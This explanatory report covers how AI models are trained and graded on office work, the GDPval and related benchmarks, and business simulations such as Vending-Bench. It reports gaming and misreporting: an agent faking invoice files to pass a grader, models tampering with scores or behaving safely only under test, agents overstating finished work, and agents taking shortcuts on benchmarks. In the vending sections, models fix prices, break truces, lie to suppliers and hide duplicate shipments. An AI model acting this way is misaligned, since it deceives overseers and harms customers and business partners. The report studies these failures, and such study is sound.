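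Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They sometimes accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. They also gave credit for claims that weren't in the answer, and accepted answers that were on the right topic but missed the specific point. Graders could make the same mistakes with a criterion in an office rubric, such as "identifies the risk and recommends a response".

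### Comparing two pieces of work

A judge may be able to tell which of two reports is better even if they can't list everything a good report needs. GDPval's human graders, for example, compare pieces of work with each other.

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked their three checking models to compare answers from before and after training. In the medical run with the strong grader, the checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric points were for including something, and less than 9% were for avoiding something or getting facts right.

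These judges were also AI models, and the researchers ran each kind of training only once. But there is similar evidence from lawyers. Harvey's studies compared pieces of work and found that false statements were a main factor in which ones lawyers preferred. The rubric had missed this, so Artificial Analysis added its check for false statements.

Testers often turn comparisons into scores with the Elo system from chess. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 121 Elo points on one version of GDPval. Under the Elo formula, Opus 4.8 should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−121/400)), or about 67%, of its comparisons with GPT-5.5. For training, a developer could use the share of comparisons that an attempt wins as its reward. Comparing every pair among 64 attempts would take 2,016 judgements, while comparing each attempt with one reference document would take only 64.

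Comparisons set no minimum standard. If four memos miss the same fatal risk, one of them still wins. If all four are equally good, the judge may choose on style, and training will then reinforce that style. A memo that hides a problem may also beat one that discloses it, unless the judge checks both against the source documents.

### Waiting for a later result

The developer can also wait and score the work by its results, which can capture qualities that a rubric or a judge would miss. For example, a sales email might score poorly on the rubric and still bring in the most customers. Some results, such as clicks on a website, arrive quickly, but a change in company strategy could take years to show results.

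Results also depend on luck. Suppose a new pricing plan raises a shop's revenue by 5%, while weekly revenue varies by about 20% for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the shop would need about 250 weeks of data on each plan. A simulation can produce this data quickly, but its customers behave only as programmed.

A result doesn't show how the model achieved it. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all its tests, but on Vending-Bench 2, with both at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. We can't tell from the balances alone whether Opus 4.8 was unlucky, made worse decisions or mistreated suppliers and customers less often.

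The developer also has to choose when to measure. If the reward is this month's revenue, a model can sell at discounts that will hurt the business next month. Measuring later makes this less attractive, but Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* warns that if developers decide rewards long after the work is done, a model could learn to tamper with the evidence in ways that last until then.

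### All or nothing, or partial credit?

For state checks and rubrics, the developer must decide what to do with work that is partly right. Suppose four attempts at a legal memo meet 40, 50, 55 and 56 of its 56 criteria. The group-relative formula then gives these advantages:

| Criteria met | Advantage with all-or-nothing reward | Advantage with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.58 | −1.62 |
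| 50 | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| 55 | −0.58 | +0.75 |
| 56 | +1.73 | +0.91 |

An all-or-nothing reward gives the memo that misses one criterion the same score as the one that misses 16, while partial credit scores it almost as high as the perfect memo. That high score makes sense if the memo only lacks a heading, but not if it omits the risk that would make the deal fail. If the best attempt had also missed a criterion, the all-or-nothing rewards would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

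Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard measured this effect in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). They trained a small model to rewrite search queries, using a group of eight attempts at each prompt. With an all-or-nothing reward, scores differed within only 6.5% of groups. With a graded reward, which combined search results with a rubric based on expert judgements, this rose to 44%. The gain in search quality was much smaller. With the graded reward, the right passage appeared in the top three results up to 6% more often.

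Partial credit can create loopholes. If the reward on the Meridian task were the fraction of checks passed, an agent that did nothing would get 0.5 for passing the three negative checks. An agent that updated the right deal but emailed the correct details to everybody would also get 0.5, because it would pass the three positive checks. Zapier suggests partial credit as a training reward but doesn't use it for its leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* closes this loophole by counting completed objectives and broken rules separately. The leading model on that benchmark completed about 94% of objectives but scored 79.3% once rule-breaking counted against it.

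Adding up points also hides which criteria an attempt met. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model from exam scoring to estimate quality from the pattern of passes and failures. The method improved the average score by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO across four sets of questions.

### How hard should a task be?

Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts because, with an all-or-nothing reward, a group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. If the pass rate is *p* and there are *n* independent attempts, the chance of this is:

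1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds once in 64 tries on average, about 63% of groups of 64 tries will be useful, meaning that they contain at least one success. If it succeeds once in 128 tries, this falls to 39%.

If a model never succeeds at a task, the task may be too hard for it or impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with no successes is risky unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Zapier's hints serve a similar purpose. Another interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because practising on the easier tasks can help the model learn to do the hardest ones.

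Small changes in wording can make a task much harder or easier. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on a set of scheduling tasks about 90% of the time when the instructions gave the calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% of the time when the instructions described the calendar in ordinary language.

One interviewee would drop a task at a pass rate of about 70%, probably because the model has little left to learn from it and the same computing power could go to a harder task. The formula doesn't explain this choice, because a task with a 70% pass rate still has a strong effect on the model. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a pass rate of p, the average size of the advantages in a group is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at a 50% pass rate, 0.92 at 70% and only 0.25 at one in 64.

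Partial credit makes the pass rate less important for training. A legal task that no model has passed can still be useful if some attempts meet more criteria than others.

### Reward hacking in workplace tasks

One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might cheat on coding tasks by finding the solution in a later version of the same project. Models can cheat in other ways on office tasks. Shepard and Salimans looked for these by running RL on AutomationBench, and then tightened the checks.

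*Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a computer terminal, describes an agent that had to extract figures from a folder of invoices but accidentally deleted the originals. The agent created placeholder files with the same names and typed the results in by hand, reasoning that the grader would probably look only at the final state. It scored 0, but in a real office it would have left a company with fake invoices.

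Researchers have also deliberately built loopholes into training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained models in four games, each with a different flaw. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Some behaved safely only when a situation looked like a test, and some overstated how likely their answers were to be correct. Others copied text to do better on an automatic quality measure, or changed a score that the software had left exposed.

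In some cases the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while they learned the trick, so a developer watching only performance would have missed it. The tricks carried over to other situations to a limited extent, and new models trained to imitate a cheating model learned them too. In several cases the tricks persisted more when learned through RL than through imitation. The experiments show that models can learn to exploit flawed environments, but not how common such flaws are in the environments developers buy.

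Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a researcher's account of similar problems in everyday use. The researcher found that models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program couldn't easily check. The researcher suspects that training is the cause, because if a grader can't easily see that part of a job is missing, a model can score higher by skipping the hard part and not mentioning it.

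This account comes mainly from one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. The false reports of success on AutomationBench show that the problem also occurs on tasks a program can check. But some of those models may not have noticed their mistakes, which would be a failure of ability rather than honesty.

### Have graders and models improved?

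There is good evidence that models have become less prone to reward hacking. Barber and Denain wrote in early 2026 that models had improved in this respect over the previous year. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, released after the models in Redwood's account, was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flaws in code unreported. Better graders also help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, switching from the weak grader to the strong one reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on a seven-point scale.

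But the problem hasn't gone away. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test from August, planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Most of the seven agents cheated more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Adding a rule about valid methods to the prompt reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points. Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.8, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding. However, Anthropic also noticed that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its work would be graded. The effect on its behaviour seemed modest, but the company considers the trend worth watching.

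The Redwood Research author expects progress to depend on how easy the work is to check. The author gives about a 70% chance that the problems will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like those in the account, but thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Many business decisions are like this, since experts might argue for weeks about whether a company's strategy was sound.

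## What does GDPval measure, and what does it show about training?

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, measures how well AI models do professional work. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because OpenAI chose occupations from the industries that contribute most to the American economy. A model gets a brief like one an employee might get from a manager and produces a document, spreadsheet, drawing or other file. A professional from the relevant occupation then compares the result with a human expert's work. Because OpenAI develops AI models itself, the test is a clue to what it wants its models to be good at, and perhaps to what it trains them on.

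### Choosing the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, finance, health care and government. It includes the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, except retail, which has only four. GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

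GDPval covers lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also concierges, pharmacists, registered nurses and police supervisors. A nursing task might be writing a care plan. The test includes the paperwork of such jobs and leaves out the physical work.

OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience to write tasks from their own work. They had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. They wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, and OpenAI published five per occupation, or 220. At least three people reviewed each task. OpenAI reports that experts take seven hours per task on average, but a few very long tasks raise that figure. Half of the tasks in the full set take four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours. At the median wage for the occupation, a typical task is worth about $147.

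### From brief to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces the brief for one of the public tasks, in which an audio and video technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plot, a diagram that shows each venue how to set up the stage. The band has two main singers, a drummer who also sings, a guitarist, and a bass player who also plays accordion and acoustic guitar. The brief specifies who needs a microphone, who listens through earpieces and who needs a floor speaker. The plot must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

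Parts of this task have a right answer. The band needs five wedges, one for each musician, and two earpiece feeds for the singers. The technician has to number the wedges counterclockwise from stage right, which is on the left of the page because the musicians face the audience. So the correct order is bass, first singer, second singer, guitar, drums.

Other parts need judgement. A stage crew has to read the plot quickly, and a complete plot may be too cluttered for that. The brief is also slightly ambiguous, so two good technicians might list different inputs. The guitarist wants to hear the guitar through a wedge, which requires an input, but the plot doesn't have to include extra instrument microphones.

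An experienced technician reads the brief and ranks two or more unlabelled plots, including one by a human professional. The verdict is that the model's plot is better than the human's, as good, or worse. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, so a model got nine verdicts per task. A model with four wins, one tie and four losses on a task would have a win rate of 44% and a win-or-tie rate of 56%.

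Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. Nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks comes to 1,980 per model, or close to a year of full-time work if experts make them one at a time.

Experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two experts' scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected from picking winners at random. Experts could sometimes guess which model had done the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

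### The first results

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the September 2025 results. In 47.6% of comparisons, experts rated its work as good as or better than the human professional's. It was especially good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI's models had improved quickly, from GPT-4o in spring 2024, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, to GPT-5 in summer 2025, which won 39.0%.

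The researchers asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work that had lost in the original comparisons. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better.

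In its announcement, OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. This counts only the time and cost of running the model. In practice someone has to check the work and, if it isn't good enough, do the task again. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert needs 404 minutes to do a public task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert, so it took about 4.5 minutes. If the expert redoes every task that the model doesn't win, the expected time is:

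4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than working alone.

GDPval scores kept rising. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had a win-or-tie rate of 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

### GDPval-AA and the models of late 2026

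For newer models, the fullest set of results comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. Models can use a command line and browse the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts each task once and a panel of judges compares pairs of submissions. An early version used a single AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, where only the difference between two ratings matters. A 121-point lead, like Claude Opus 4.8's over GPT-5.5, means winning about two out of three comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

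The current version, v2.1, sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points and rates other models relative to it. Some of the leading results are:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Elo rating | Expected share of wins against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 1866 | 82% |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 1857 | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | 1856 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 1830 | 79% |
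| Qwen4 Max | November | 1809 | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 1733 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 1730 | 68% |

Opus 5.5 should beat Opus 5, which is only two months older, about 69% of the time. It leads Fable 5.2 by only 36 points, which means it should win 55% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top few models could easily be wrong. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, although OpenAI wrote the tasks.

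These ratings compare AI models with each other, so they don't show how often a model matches a professional. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the previous version anchored its scale to human professional work. The anchor is now a DeepSeek model, and Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 means that judges prefer its work to DeepSeek's about four times in five. Both models' work might be better than an expert's, or neither's might be. The 2026 ratings are therefore not a continuation of the rise from 47.6% to 74%.

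### A preferred document is not a completed job

GDPval tasks are unusually well defined and self-contained. The expert graders considered 89% of the briefs well specified, and a model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback. OpenAI left out work that requires talking to other people, using a company's proprietary software, handling personal data or relying heavily on unwritten knowledge. The public tasks cover 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or about 14%.

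Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the clear briefs help. They wrote versions that were 42% as long on average and left out details such as where to find particular data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This matters because employees often get short instructions and are expected to know or find out the rest.

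A good answer to a clear question can also miss something important. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly found that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on gains of up to $250,000. But she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027. The agent didn't mention this deadline. Anna hadn't asked about it, but missing it could cost her a lot if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer.

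The documents are also only part of the jobs they come from. In one GDPval task that Brand and Burnham summarise, the model has to prepare a quote for a prospective client, as an account manager at a medical equipment company would. It gets a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards and makes a spreadsheet. A real account manager might also have to find the client, negotiate the price and deal with a late delivery. An expert can prefer the model's quote even if the client would have turned it down.

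Some newer tests cover larger pieces of work. Artificial Analysis leaves GDPval-AA out of its main index of model ability and gives a 15% weight to AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks in four simulated business projects. Each project lasts several weeks and comes with thousands of files. But a model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work, so a bad decision in the first week doesn't affect its work in the third. The model also receives the exact names of the files it must submit.

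### Could a model work at Epoch?

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a November trial in which Epoch AI tested six models on its own employees' work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, which is stricter than GDPval's. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of model ability.

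An October round of the same project tested slightly older models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

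In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work against the criteria it would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that the task was fine to automate. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. This score isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval, which is the share of its work that experts considered at least as good as a professional's.

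Models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but put too much into a chart. In GDPval's terms, both models failed to work out what a good result would look like.

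Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent the whole economy, and Epoch's staff set the standard. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks as models master them can keep the average score low even as more work is automated.

Still, the result is a good reason not to infer from high GDPval scores that models can replace employees. Models produce a piece of work in both kinds of test, but in Epoch's they had to find more of the context themselves, and their work had to be good enough to publish, not just better than one competing document.

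### Freelance projects and professional services

Two other tests gave very different impressions of the same generation of models. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork. Clients paid about $600 per project on average. APEX-Agents, from Mercor, has 480 tasks for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Brand and Burnham compared them with GDPval in February 2026:

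| Test | Average time for a person | How the work succeeds | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | An expert rates it at least as good as a human's | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI judge checks it against a rubric | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Experts rate it at least as good as the freelancer's | 4% |

Models score much lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, so task length doesn't explain the scores. In APEX-Agents, the model has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. Mercor's experts also used language models to help them make the tasks harder, so the tasks may be more difficult than typical work.

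The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work. One project, which took a freelancer 60 hours, was to make a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds. Models were at a disadvantage because they used Linux computers, which don't run programs such as Photoshop, and at first had only an hour per project. The testers later improved the software and allowed more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

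These scores are ten months old and are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. On AutomationBench, for example, the best scores more than quadrupled between April and December. The comparison is more useful as a warning about GDPval, because depending on the test, a reader in the same month could have concluded that AI matched professionals on most tasks or failed at nearly all of them.

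Real payment doesn't make the work open-ended either. A client on Upwork who orders earbud animations has already decided what to buy, so the freelancer doesn't have to work out whether animations will sell more earbuds.

### Does a test show what a developer trains on?

Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI told Axios that GDPval was a key way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's goal (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). People at OpenAI therefore probably look for ways to raise the score, and training is an obvious one.

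In the GDPval announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "incrementally trained an internal, experimental version of GPT‑5" to see if its performance on GDPval would improve. It did, and OpenAI described this as a pathway to further improvement. This is direct evidence that a leading developer has trained a model to get better at workplace tasks. The announcement doesn't specify the size of the improvement, the training tasks, or whether the training used RL or imitation. It also doesn't show that OpenAI used the same training for the models it sells.

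GDPval already has most of what RL would need: briefs, files, examples of good work and the task writers' rubrics. But expert grading is expensive. Each review costs about $86, so reviewing 64 attempts at one task would cost around $5,500, more than most tasks cost to buy. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time. That is close enough that developers might consider using its grades as rewards. However, the grader agrees less with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own output too highly. A model trained against it might learn to exploit its biases, as happened with the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

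GDPval has 1,320 tasks, too few to be a developer's main source of training material. A developer would probably buy or produce many similar tasks and keep GDPval for testing. Pan and colleagues did this on a small scale, training a model on office tasks of their own and testing it on GDPval.

But scores can rise without any training on office work. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting. It then looked at its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points without changing its weights. Giving models more time to reason also raised scores. So a model that became more careful through training on mathematics and code might score higher too.

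Models may also score well on GDPval-AA because developers trained them for it. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, much as schools prepare students for the SAT. GDPval-AA uses only the 220 public GDPval tasks, which anyone has been able to download since September 2025. OpenAI could test for such training by running the same models on its 1,100 unpublished tasks. If a model did much better on the public tasks, its developer had probably trained it on them or on close copies.

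Mercor and Surge, which sell training tasks to AI developers, also publish newer benchmarks of professional work. SemiAnalysis made the 206 tasks in its benchmark, GDPx, with 14 specialised data companies. A firm that can write and grade a hard tax task for a benchmark can write another one for training, so these benchmarks show at least that such material is available, though not who buys it.

GDPval's choice of occupations is weaker evidence of what models are trained on. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that selecting areas of work by their share of GDP is a mistake, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. GDPx leaves out government and real estate and covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research. If developers choose training tasks the way GDPx chooses its areas, a concierge's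 work could be in GDPval but almost absent from training.

OpenAI's marketing is more consistent with training on ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a model that can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and draft summaries in a document editor. Companies that sell training environments offer the same kinds of tasks. A product description doesn't prove how OpenAI trained the model, but together with the GPT-5 experiment and the market for office environments, it makes training on workplace tasks very likely.

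### Is GDPval economic, open-ended or both?

GDPval tasks are economic, since they come from paid occupations and OpenAI estimated a dollar value for each. They are open-ended only in the sense that there is no best possible answer. Patwardhan and colleagues see this as an advantage because they can replace the human work that models are compared against with a stronger model's work and keep measuring improvement. RL could use such comparisons as rewards, updating the baseline in the same way, long after models had overtaken the experts.

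An instruction to maximise profit is open-ended in other ways, because the model has to decide what to work on, keep going after each piece of work, and deal with the results of its earlier choices. GDPval includes tasks done by sales managers and general managers, but experts judge the forecasts and presentations without waiting to see whether the company makes money. GDPval is therefore good evidence that developers care about economic tasks, and together with OpenAI's experiment it is evidence that they train on them, but it provides almost no evidence that they train models to maximise profit.

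OpenAI plans to make later versions of GDPval more interactive and to include more tasks that require resolving ambiguity. For example, a model might have to talk to a client before deciding to write a legal brief. Training on tasks like that would teach some of the skills needed to run a business, even if the reward still depended on the quality of the brief.

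## How well do AI models run a business for profit?

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models, goes further than GDPval by giving a model a business to run and measuring how much money it ends up with. In its best-known simulation, the leading model now turns $500 into more than $16,000 in a year. Models have had much more trouble earning real money. On November 30, 2026, three leading models opened 15 real businesses between them, and all 15 lost money. These trials show what models can do and how they behave when profit is the goal, but they don't show what developers train models on.

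### A simulated year of vending

In Vending-Bench 2, the model plays Charles Paxton, an AI agent working for a company called Vendings and Stuff. It starts with $500, a storage room on Mission Street in San Francisco and an outdoor vending machine on Bay Street. It owes $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

To sell anything, the model has to search the internet for a wholesaler, agree on a price by email and place an order. The goods go to the storage room, and the model moves them to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the account within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the model collects it. Unsold stock has no value at the end, so a model that fills its storage room in the last week wastes money.

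Andon Labs deliberately made the suppliers difficult. Some quote unreasonable prices or offer a deal and then switch to a worse one, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can come late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The model has tools for notes and reminders, which it needs because a run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

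The simulation began as a safety test. Andon Labs wanted to know when AI systems could acquire resources on their own, because a system with the wrong goals could spend what it earned on pursuing them, according to a Japanese summary of one of the company's posts (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). When work on the first version started in late 2024, models had trouble connecting one action to the next. Claude Sonnet 3.5 concluded that its bank account had been hacked and tried to contact the FBI. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to beat the human baseline on that version.

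### From $8,000 to $16,000

In February 2026, according to Futurism, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 on Vending-Bench 2 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. Scores have roughly doubled since then:

| Model | Result known by | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 |
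| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $16,484 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 |

The September figures are from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The November figures are from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 that lists Fable 5.2 twelfth in the full table.

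Each balance is an average of only five or six runs, so luck affects it. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, so its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 means very little. The rise over the year is much larger than these margins. As of September, a straight line through the successive record scores climbs by $822 a month.

Models still have plenty of room to improve. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times what Gemini 4 Carbon made.

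The balances also leave out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs paid $810 in fees for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees would shrink Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

Skill at office documents doesn't predict these results well. Opus 5.5 has the highest rating on GDPval-AA, 133 points above Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon makes nearly 80% more money in the vending simulation. Andon Labs found that the best performers use their tools steadily all year and buy their stock cheaply, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. Models that can negotiate lower prices therefore have a big advantage, and some lie to suppliers to get them.

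### Several machines on one street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete, each running its own vending machine at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each model's score is its own bank balance.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch report, describes games from July between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models wrote to each other under human names. They knew their rivals were AI models but not which model was using which name. They could also write to their "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never acted.

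In one game, all three models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. This reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report Sol to management, because Sol's conduct was competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and demanded that it penalise or disqualify Opus.

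TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which bars companies from agreeing on a minimum price. It later made similar proposals anyway, such as dividing up the products so that the vending machines wouldn't compete. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals across all its games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi.

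Several Claude models have colluded on prices. Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the arena in February. In June, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games.

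By contrast, Andon Labs found that the next model, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either.

All three still deceived their suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged "for months", though it had been buying from that distributor for about three weeks.

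Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for Coke, when the real price was $2.55. When a supplier sent the same shipment twice, Grok kept quiet about it and wrote this into its notes as a policy. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to take off sale.

### Did profit depend on misconduct?

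The best evidence that it didn't comes from comparing Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In six arena games, Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54. Sol refunded $655, about 77 times as much, and TechRepublic reports that Sol still won.

Opus gained only about $108 per game by refusing. That is a little over 1% of a typical result in the September arena games, where the models' average final balances were between about $7,900 and $10,500. A model can easily make up $108 by buying its stock for a few cents less per item.

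Sol proposed the $2.15 price floor and then cheated on it, so the comparison shows that a model could win while paying refunds, but not that it could win honestly. GPT-6 Astra is a better example of an honest winner. Andon Labs reports that it never lied, and it had the highest balance of any model in September. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the arena without deceiving anyone, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's posts.

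Comparing different models can't settle whether lying helps, because an honest model may be better at everything else. A cleaner experiment would run the same model many times, with and without a rule against false statements. A lie can clearly help in an individual deal. With the invented quote, Opus 5.5 paid 35 cents less per soda. At ten sodas a day, that would save about $1,280 a year, far more than it could save by refusing refunds.

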